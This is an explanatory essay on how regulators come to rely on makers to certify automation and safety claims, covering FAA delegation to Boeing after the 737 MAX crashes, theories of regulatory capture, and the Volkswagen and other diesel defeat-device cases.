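# Delegated self-certification and regulatory capture in approving automation that replaces human control

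## How makers come to certify their own automation

Safety rules in many industries require a person to do a particular job, such as serving as second pilot, watching the road while driving, or inspecting railway track. A company that automates one of these jobs may ask the regulator to approve the machine and eventually to drop the requirement for a person, arguing that the machine is safer. The regulator has to decide whether that is true, but the company owns most of the evidence, such as test results, engineering analyses, and logs from machines already in use.

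Regulators faced this problem long before anyone proposed driverless vehicles. In the United States, people outside the government have done part of its aircraft approval work since the 1920s. Congress has repeatedly expanded the practice since 1958, according to the *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*, testimony from the then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Arrangements in other industries differ in how much they leave to the maker.

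### Four arrangements

Under *self-certification* the maker itself declares that its product meets the rules, and nobody approves the product before sale. Under *delegation* the regulator keeps the approval but formally transfers some of the work behind it to people whom the maker employs or hires. *Type approval* means that an authority approves a model before sale, usually after tests on a sample or prototype. A *third-party certifier* is a body, neither maker nor regulator, that attests that a product or claim meets a standard. On paper they compare like this:

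| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The regulator writes the standard; the maker chooses how to satisfy itself | The maker | The maker | Nobody before sale; the regulator can force a recall |
| Delegation | The regulator | The maker, with its own approved engineers overseeing | The maker | The regulator |
| Type approval | The authorities that write the regulation | A test body or the maker, often before a witness | The maker | The approval authority |
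| Third-party certification | Whoever writes the standard, sometimes the certifier | The certifier, often working from the maker's records | Usually the maker | The certifier, though refusal blocks a sale only if a law or a buyer insists on the certificate |

American cars are the standard case of self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before makers build them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes, but it can order recalls. It also spot-checks cars by buying them from ordinary dealers and paying independent laboratories to test them against the federal standards, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office. If a car appears to fail, the agency opens an investigation, in which the maker may examine the car and question the laboratory's staff.

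The spot check is better than it may sound because the maker picks neither the car nor the laboratory, but it depends on the laboratory being able to run the test. An NHTSA notice that supersedes a 2016 letter to Google allows makers to certify vehicles whose novel design rules out the agency's test procedures. The agency can't use the ordinary spot check on those vehicles and has to enforce the standard some other way.

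Delegation is stricter in law. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the FAA deputises engineers at the aircraft makers, typically people with 15 to 20 years' experience who work on the aircraft they assess. The maker usually nominates and pays them, while the FAA selects, trains and supervises them. The agency is also supposed to design the tests and make the final finding, but it has sometimes delegated the test design too. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough to decide what the tests should be.

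The question of whether this is self-certification under another name came up at a Senate hearing in March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023) records Elwell telling senators that the FAA does "not allow self-certification of any kind." Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that the FAA cannot properly oversee or overrule a manufacturer's employees if the manufacturer has the facts and the agency doesn't. The two positions are compatible, because Elwell was describing the FAA's legal power to refuse approval and Blumenthal was questioning whether the agency would know enough to use it.

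Europe approves cars by type approval. A national authority grants the approval, and the maker typically hires a test body recognised by that authority to run or witness the tests. The authority can therefore refuse a car before the first sale, but the maker pays the body closest to the evidence. Most third-party certifiers are also paid by the makers they assess. Type approval and delegation can overlap, because an FAA certificate is also a type approval, and delegation describes who does the work behind it.

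### Why regulators accept them

Makers may come to certify their own automation more because regulators lack expertise than because they lack money, which is the usual explanation. Downer's example is one of the simpler tests in aviation, in which testers run a jet engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The bird has to strike the engine's most vulnerable point, which somebody must work out from the shape of the blade and the bird's mass and speed. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots, but critics wanted 250, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test milder because of the way the blade slices it, and the pilots' union doubted that too. Speed is only one parameter in one test of one component. Downer argues that such judgements take hands-on familiarity that regulators don't have and could not buy, even with unlimited budgets.

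On Downer's account, the FAA cannot check every claim about a wing, so it judges whether the engineer who vouches for the wing is competent and honest. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. It is a sensible response to the regulator's ignorance, but it leaves the regulator poorly equipped to catch a problem that an honest engineer gets wrong or never hears about.

Staffing was another reason to delegate. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under the FAA's two main branches rose by 330 percent, while the agency's certification staff grew by 31 percent. That took the ratio from about three designees per staff member to 11. By 1993, Congress's audit office estimated that 90 to 95 percent of regulatory activities were delegated. Elwell told the Senate Commerce Committee that ending delegation would require roughly 10,000 more FAA employees and about $1.8 billion, but he insisted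 that the system was not just a way to stretch resources.

Speed is another reason to delegate. Even with delegation, the 737 MAX took five years to certify and 110,000 hours of work by FAA engineers and test pilots, according to FAA testimony by Burleson (2019). That is about eleven people working full time over those five years, so much of the work must have been done outside the FAA. A regulator that did everything itself would need either far more staff or far more time.

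Several official reviews of the designee system relied on the argument that the conflict of interest is smaller than it looks, because crashes are terrible for business. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 80s damaged the DC-10's reputation, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. If makers' interests really did align with the public's, certification would be unnecessary. Makers also stake the whole company on a new design, and it is hard to believe that this doesn't affect how much risk they accept.

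The argument also generalizes poorly, because it depends on visible victims and rapid harm. Diesel exhaust involves neither, and carmakers fitted diesel cars with *defeat devices*, design features that weaken emission controls in normal use.

### Regulatory capture

When an approval of this kind goes wrong, people tend to say that the industry had captured its regulator. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Industries organise to get things that only the state can provide, above all barriers against new competitors. The public mostly doesn't notice, because each such favour costs it little. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J.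 Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railways less because the average rail haul was longer. Those three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

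This is consistent with railways and farmers having fought over the rules. It falls far short of showing that industries in general control their regulators, and an essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. A deeper problem is Stigler's method, which deduces a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a beneficiary will find one.

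In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." To establish capture, an analyst has to make a claim about what the public interest was that could be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are currently the more common mistake.

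They also distinguish *strong* capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from *weak* capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them, so the regulator is worth repairing.

The public interest is hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one workable benchmark, the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. This benchmark helps more when a statute sets a test for safety than when it leaves the test to the agency.

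Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes a softer route to the same result, in which regulators may come to favour an industry's view because they see its people as part of their own group, look up to them, or move in the same circles. Kwak recounts a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up the new US consumer finance agency. An employee of the institution's existing regulator told an executive "No, I'm one of you" when the executive introduced himself, having taken the employee for one of the visitors.

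Laboratory experiments show that people trust and reward fellow members of even arbitrary groups. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that it is very hard to prove that this has decided any particular regulation. A maker's engineer who exercises delegated authority while sitting among colleagues seems an obvious candidate for this kind of influence, which is a reason to look for it but doesn't establish that it occurs.

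### Telling capture from information dependence

A regulator can also fail without favouring anyone, through *information dependence*, its reliance on the maker for the facts it needs. Even stubborn, public-spirited engineers will still approve a dangerous machine if the danger appears only in a file they never see.

Writers on capture often treat a regulator's ignorance and its unwillingness to act as the same problem. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on "information capture", in which interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions. The distinction matters because data and engineers would help a regulator that lacks the facts but do little for one that has them and ignores them.

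The best evidence for telling capture from dependence is who knew the damaging fact, and when. Capture becomes a serious possibility if the agency's specialists knew it and their managers overrode them to suit the maker. If the fact never left the company, the simpler explanation is that the agency depended on the maker for information. The agency's response once it learns the truth is also evidence, since a regulator that was merely uninformed should change its mind fairly quickly.

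If an agency delegates because it depends on makers' expertise, it should delegate most where the technology is newest. Downer reports roughly this pattern. In the 1989 review, FAA branches for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, while branches for less innovative work, such as aircraft structures, had delegated least. If capture were the main cause, delegation should instead follow the maker's commercial stakes, whether or not the engineering was hard. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the newest systems are often the ones in which makers have the most money at stake.

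*Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) provides evidence of intent. It describes how an aircraft manufacturers' group got language it favoured into the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. The language called for full use of delegation and created an industry-centred body to oversee the agency's performance and make recommendations on its employees' pay. This is evidence of what the industry intended and did, but not of whether the public was worse off as a result. The 2018 Act also cannot explain the approval of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had completed in March 2017. Earlier lobbying might explain it, but that would need separate evidence.

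Deliberate concealment is hard to classify as capture. A maker that hides a fact from its regulator acts with intent and sways the regulator's decision in its own favour, but nobody at the agency has yielded to its influence. It makes more sense to treat this as the maker exploiting the regulator's dependence on it for information, and to keep "capture" for cases where the industry has changed the rules or how the regulator applies them.

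### What a superiority claim contains

A *superiority claim* states that an automated system performs a task more safely than the people who now do it. Some rules require only an *equivalent level of safety*, meaning that the applicant must show that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the one it replaces. Either claim depends on choices about the task, the human comparator, the conditions, the measure and the exposure.

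Suppose a company reports that its driving system has one crash per million miles, against two for human drivers.

- **The task.** If a person takes over at roadworks and in heavy rain, the system has never done that part of the job. The good record belongs to the person and the machine together, and it is weak evidence about the machine alone, which is what matters if the plan is to remove the person.
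- **The human comparator.** An average over all drivers includes drunk ones and twenty-year-old cars. If sober drivers in new cars crash 0.8 times per million miles, the machine is worse than they are.
- **The conditions.** Crashes per mile are rarer on motorways than on city streets. A system that drives mostly on motorways will beat an all-roads average without being any better at driving.
- **The measure.** The comparison fails if the company counts only crashes that set off an airbag while the human figure includes every dent that someone reported to the police.
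- **The exposure.** This is the miles, hours or cases over which one counts events, and so the denominator of the rate. Somebody has to decide which miles belong to the machine, for instance when a person grabs the wheel two seconds before impact.

The number of miles driven also limits what anyone can know about rare events. Suppose people cause one death per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently, a machine exactly as dangerous as people has probability e^(−*m*/100) of driving *m* million miles without a death. At 10 million miles that is about 90 percent, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence that the machine is safer. The probability drops below 5 percent only at around 300 million miles. Companies usually can't wait that long, so they count less serious events and argue that these track the serious ones. That further assumption may well be right, but it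 also needs checking.

The company makes most of these choices because it has the logs. People can honestly disagree about each one, as they can about the speed of the bird in the engine test, so all of this can happen without anyone lying.

A law might require a human operator except where an automated system does the job more safely. The scope of that exception depends on the certifier's findings, even if the law's drafters thought of it as narrow. A certifier that accepts a comparator or a set of conditions that favors the automation can make the requirement meaningless without anyone voting to repeal it. Whoever certifies that the system is safer therefore decides whether the human operator stays. Under delegation, much of that decision may fall to the maker's own employees. Under self-certification, all of it falls to the maker, at least until a regulator steps in.

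Wrongly approving a claim that automation outperforms people is also harder to undo than most certification mistakes. Pilots or inspectors remain after an ordinary component is wrongly approved and might notice the error, but automation approved on this claim replaces them. After some years, there are no current figures for human performance against which to recheck the claim.

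## What changed in FAA delegation after the 737 MAX

In 2018, Congress called for full use of delegation. In 2020, the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* removed from the U.S. Code an instruction to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual. The act did not end delegation, and Boeing still holds an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit inside the company do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

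### The 2020 Act

The Act's disclosure rules are the most direct response to MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots in both 737 MAX crashes. If a system can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, the manufacturer must now tell the FAA how it works and how it can fail. The manufacturer must also report later changes that would materially alter what it submitted, and the pilots' manuals must describe the system. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The rules address the FAA's dependence on manufacturers for information, but the FAA can only punish omissions it discovers.

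Another provision bars the FAA from delegating approval of a design feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing, for example, had assumed that crews would quickly counter a misfiring MCAS. The FAA can waive this requirement for tasks it considers routine.

Since January 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each new delegate a design company selects, and it can withdraw its approval at any time. The criteria include technical skill, knowledge of the rules, a clean enforcement record and good moral character. Financial independence is not a criterion, and it would be hard to require because the Act says delegates must be employees, contractors or consultants of the company, or employees of its suppliers.

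Congress tried to manage that conflict of interest by banning interference with delegates. It is now illegal for a supervisor at an airliner maker to threaten or harass delegates, or to give them other duties that conflict with their FAA work. Under the Act, threats and harassment count only if they are "blatant or egregious", so a disappointing pay rise does not qualify. Delegates report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and passes the results to the FAA. Neither the company nor the agency may stop delegates from talking to FAA staff directly.

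Fewer provisions deal with capture. FAA supervisors may not oversee a company that employed them within the past year, and former FAA inspectors and engineers may not represent manufacturers before the agency for two years after leaving it. Congress also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff. Elwell's estimate for ending delegation implies about $180,000 per employee, so this would pay for roughly 150 people.

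### The expert panel

The Act ordered an expert review of companies authorised to design and build airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel should have convened within 30 days but didn't until March 2023, more than two years late. By law it had 24 seats, five for FAA employees, and it could enter Boeing's premises and read unredacted records. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA published the panel's conclusions in February 2024 in its *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

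The panel credited Boeing with moving its more than 1,000 delegates into a separate management structure that left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Managers could still punish a delegate through salary or furlough ranking. Some delegates said their bosses treated them differently or that they received new assignments they had not asked for. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's delegated work. Most of this is too subtle for the Act's ban on interference to cover.

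Boeing's wider safety culture was also worrying. Employees were unsure which reporting system to use and doubted that the main one was anonymous, so they preferred to tell their managers. The managers did not consistently enter these reports in the company's safety system. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its efforts to strengthen its delegate unit had worked, but Boeing did not provide any.

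Interviews can't establish how common retaliation was, and the panel acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative. Still, it issued the report without dissent, even though its members included FAA officials and union representatives who might have been expected to disagree. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations: 44 for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both.

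FAA staff told the panel about cases where Boeing had reached agreements with FAA management that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's delegates, without consulting either. One would expect this under regulatory capture, but the evidence is thin because the panel did not say how often it happened or whether the overruled specialists were right.

### The door plug

In January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had removed the plug for repairs at its Renton factory and put it back without the four bolts that secure it. The NTSB also found gaps in Boeing's quality assurance and ineffective FAA oversight of how Boeing removed and refitted parts, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New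 Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

The approved design included the bolts, but the factory left them out, so the failure is weak evidence against delegated design approval. It is more relevant to production, where Boeing's delegates also carry out inspections for the FAA.

The Alaska accident also weakens the case for having the government sign for every aircraft. By January 2024 the FAA had been issuing all 737 MAX airworthiness certificates itself for more than four years, so the FAA, not Boeing's delegates, did the last check on the Alaska aircraft. A missing bolt may already be hidden when an official inspects the finished aircraft.

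### Who signs for each aircraft

An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and is separate from approval of the design. Boeing therefore kept its delegated design work when the FAA took back the authority to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019. The FAA took back the same authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from 1 June. On 29 September it began to let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for all aircraft of both types. It explained that, over eight months, production quality findings had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own (FAA, 2026).

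Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare the FAA's inspectors with Boeing's delegates, since both see aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the comparison would have detected. Everyone in the factory could also know whose week it was. And agreement between the two groups shows only that Boeing's delegates do about as well as the FAA at the final stage, where the door plug defect went unnoticed.

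The FAA relaxed its limits on production over the same period. After the blowout it had held Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and to 47 in summer 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the aim was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften the rules for Boeing (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). One could read his remark as a sign of early capture or of ordinary good management, but it isn't enough to show which reading is right.

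### The case for delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, severely criticized the FAA's handling of MCAS but defended the principle of delegation. It concluded that, with adequate FAA engagement and oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise ..." In the panel's view, the problem with the MAX was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, said the American system needed improvement but was not broken, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

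There is an equally strong practical argument for keeping delegation. Elwell's estimate of the staff and money needed to end it may be self-serving, since the FAA was defending its own system, but even a fraction of either would be hard to find. The FAA would have to recruit more than 1,000 people, many of them specialists, just to replace Boeing's delegates. The expert panel found that both Boeing and the FAA were already struggling to keep experienced people. The obvious recruits would be the delegates themselves, but their judgement is valuable because they work with new designs every day, and they would gradually lose that contact after moving to the FAA.

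Delegation may also let the government use its inspectors better. The FAA argues that inspectors who no longer write routine certificates can watch critical assembly stages instead. The door plug blowout supports this argument, because someone watching the repair would have had a far better chance of noticing the missing bolts than someone signing for the finished aircraft.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), the record of an April 2024 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that commercial jets had no fatal accidents in 2023. Flying became extremely safe during decades in which the FAA delegated most of its certification work, so delegation is compatible with safety. This safety record is less informative about new automation, because it covers mostly mature designs, with pilots on board to deal with whatever the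 certifiers had missed.

### How much engagement the FAA can provide

The defence of delegation depends on the regulator being engaged. The best evidence that the FAA can be is its approval of the 737 MAX-7, a shorter version of the aircraft, on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) says that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. It also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the existing one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

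Boeing had earlier asked for a safety exemption so that the MAX-7 could enter service sooner. Senator Tammy Duckworth told the 2024 hearing that the company was still pursuing the exemption weeks after the door plug blew out, and withdrew the request only under pressure. That pressure may not have come mainly from the FAA, but the FAA did not approve the aircraft until Boeing had changed the design. The review took almost a decade, which suggests how long this kind of engagement can take.

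The evidence on FAA oversight of production is much worse. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024), made 16 recommendations for improving the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. It judged the agency's audits "not comprehensive enough" to catch key discrepancies on the production line (Reuters, *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production*). It also found that managers involved in a request to expand Boeing's delegated functions had not known about open investigations into undue pressure on delegates, which should have been among the first things they checked.

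The FAA also remains short of staff. In March 2026 the department's deputy inspector general, Mitch Behm, said that a shortage of inspectors made it hard for the FAA to complete all its required safety inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). An audit reported by Fortune (2026) found that the FAA had sometimes improperly inspected United Airlines' maintenance by video instead of in person. Maintenance inspectors don't certify designs, so this is only indirect evidence about Boeing, but it concerns the same agency and suggests the same staff shortage.

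More staff would not fix every problem. In 2026 the inspector general examined how the FAA had handled a hazard in the MAX's engines. The FAA board with the final say had required Boeing and the engine maker, CFM, to update the system but declined to change takeoff procedures. The inspector general found that the board had not addressed all the concerns of the FAA's own accident investigators, who thought the agency's risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The agency had the relevant expertise but its decision-makers used only part of it, which doesn't by itself establish capture.

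Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing paid the FAA fine for production and safety violations on the 737. The fine is at least an answer to Senator Duckworth's complaint that the agency had previously let misconduct pass. Duckworth cited a cockpit alert that did not work on most MAX aircraft. By the senator's account, Boeing's delegates knew about the fault and did not tell the FAA, which did nothing when it found out.

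In November 2026, four months after the FAA gave back the last of the certificates, the inspector general opened another audit. It covers the agency's oversight of aircraft makers and their suppliers. The inspector general last audited supplier oversight in 2008. The auditors will also examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing manufacturing risk, according to the German report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. An agency short of inspectors has to choose which factories and processes to watch, so it needs a sound method for assessing risk.

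## Diesel emissions software that recognised the test

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official emissions test. The cars met the legal limits during the test. On American roads they emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help to form smog, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX knowing too little about MCAS. Emissions regulators, by contrast, had correct measurements of the right pollutant, some of them from a government laboratory, but those measurements did not reflect what the same cars emitted on the road.

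### How the software detected a test

Regulators test exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published schedule that sets the car's speed for each second. The main American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the schedule is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but an engineer can also write software that checks whether a car is following it.

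In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out Volkswagen's method from the code in its engine computers and from technical documents that car tuners trade online. They could not be certain the documents were authentic, but they checked key parts against the code. Bosch supplied both the computers and the code, and carmakers set the values that adapted the code to each model.

The code contains a setting called the "acoustic condition", which indicates that a test may be under way. It comes on when the engine starts if temperatures and air pressure are within very wide bounds. The software then checks for signs that the car is not being tested. From about 2007, the most sophisticated check compared the distance the car had travelled since setting off with up to seven bands, several of which closely matched the distance a car would have covered by that point in a known official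 test. Once the car had been outside each band at least once, the software switched to its road setting.

The software treats every journey as a test until something rules that out. This default favours the maker, because treating a real journey as a test only makes the car run clean for a while, whereas missing a test would make it fail in front of a regulator.

Some versions of the software for the Volkswagen Passat also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to move when the car is being tested on rollers. Contag and colleagues date these versions to December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

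In its road setting, the software could change the fuel injection and reduce exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds exhaust back into the engine. Recirculation cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the standard required 120,000. Cheating therefore let Volkswagen avoid paying to solve this engineering problem.

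Fiat used a much simpler device. The Fiat 500X has a trap that stores nitrogen oxides and must be purged regularly, which uses extra fuel. Contag and colleagues found that the car purged the trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than the 20-minute European laboratory test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. The timer has much the same effect as such a mechanism, though it arguably doesn't detect anything.

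### Earlier cases

American regulators had seen this tactic before. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which pushed their carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel truck engines settled claims that they had sold about 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. Their software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady highway driving, which saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxides well above the level in the official test. The settlements cost the makers about $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties. The makers also had to fund work on portable equipment for measuring exhaust on the road, and West Virginia University did much of that work.

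The EPA later required trucks to meet emission limits on the road as well as in the laboratory. It did not do the same for cars, as Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) point out in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. So when Volkswagen began selling its cars, American regulators already knew about this kind of cheating and had a way to catch it, but they used that method only on trucks.

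### The West Virginia road tests

In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars on European roads emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, then commissioned West Virginia University to test European diesels sold in the United States. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

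The team rented two cars, got a third from a private owner, and checked all three for faults. It fitted them with portable measuring equipment and drove five routes in California, covering a motorway, the streets of three cities, and a mountain road near Los Angeles. Two of the cars also took the official test at the state regulator's laboratory. The 2014 report didn't name the makes, but the university's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified the two worst polluters as Volkswagens. The third car was a BMW.

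| Car | Control for nitrogen oxides | Official test in the laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Storage trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | Under 40 percent of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

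The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests started with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones, so the road figures should if anything have been lower. The BMW's results show that a diesel could meet the American limit in ordinary driving, though not on steep hills.

These findings did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues did not claim that they did. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat's emissions averaged about six times the limit but met it while the car cruised on flat stretches of highway. An innocent explanation was therefore possible, such as emissions controls that coped badly with hills and traffic. The team also warned against generalising from three cars, but a gap this large justified asking the manufacturer to explain it, even with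 a small sample.

### From the road tests to the admission

Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled cars in the United States for a software update meant to fix the problem. The California Air Resources Board tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found little improvement. The board and the EPA then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it could explain the results. In early September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a defeat device.

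The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September. It covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's general counsel acknowledged in court that employees were deleting computer files and other evidence even after the admission (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, according to the Department of Justice.

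The road tests gave the regulators a reason to question Volkswagen, but the company did not give them a real answer until it faced losing a year's sales. Without the legal power to refuse approval, the regulators might have spent much longer debating its explanations.

### Two approval systems, both fooled

American and European law both banned defeat devices, with practically identical exceptions, such as when emission controls had to be reduced to prevent engine damage. ICCT (2016) found that the two differed on disclosure and penalties. American applicants had to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls, which European carmakers did not have to do until May 2016.

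American carmakers test their own vehicles with no outside witness and send the results to the EPA. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that the agency repeats about 15 percent of the tests, some of them chosen at random. Because the EPA repeated the same test, software that recognised it when the carmaker ran it could also recognise it when the agency did. The disclosure rule also failed, because Volkswagen concealed the device. A week after the notice of violation, the EPA told all carmakers in a letter that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. The letter is reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

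Europe had more outside involvement on paper, since a recognised test body, called a *technical service*, ran or witnessed the tests. But one country's approval is valid throughout the EU, so a maker could apply to whichever authority it preferred. The maker also chose and paid the technical service. Most testing took place in the makers' own laboratories, where they could try a new model many times before inviting anyone to watch. The authorities and technical services earned a significant share of their income from fees, and a strict one risked losing business to a more lenient competitor.

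A European Parliament committee investigated for about a year, and its conclusions appear in the Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). The committee said that governments should have considered the conflicts of interest that arise when carmakers hire the technical services, and should not have relied on tests in the carmakers' laboratories. It also found that member states had broken their legal duty to monitor and enforce the ban on defeat devices. Most had run no extra tests to find out why cars polluted so much more on the road than in the laboratory.

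In its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017*, the European Commission replied that its research centre's reports had raised no specific concerns about defeat devices. Its lack of suspicion was reasonable, since a gap between laboratory and road emissions can have innocent causes, but that is a poor excuse for leaving the gap unexplained for four years.

When California's own laboratory ran the official test on the two Volkswagens, both passed. A European technical service with no financial ties to Volkswagen would have got the same result from the same test, so it is hard to blame any of this on the lack of an independent tester alone. Conflicts of interest probably matter more for what happened next, because a body that depends on carmakers for its fees has little reason to look for a problem that the rules don't require it to find.

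### Capture or dependence

Volkswagen exploited the regulators' dependence on it for information. The American agencies pursued the discrepancy once they knew about it, as one would expect of regulators that had been uninformed rather than captured.

The European authorities' record looks more like capture. They had known for years that diesels polluted far more on the road than in tests. The European Court of Auditors noted that by early 2019 no member state had penalised a carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules. Some had imposed fines under other laws, and Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony. In *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*, the campaign group Transport & Environment describes national authorities as "paralysed by regulatory capture".

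Regulatory capture is a reasonable suspicion in countries with large car industries. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, among others, for failing to penalise Volkswagen. But it also acted against Greece and Lithuania for having no system of penalties, which looks more like neglect. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires evidence that the carmakers brought about the leniency. The inquiry's published conclusions are much better evidence that governments failed to do their job than of why they failed.

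### Tuning to the test without detecting it

Volkswagen's software was unusually elaborate, but its cars were not especially dirty by European standards. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan.

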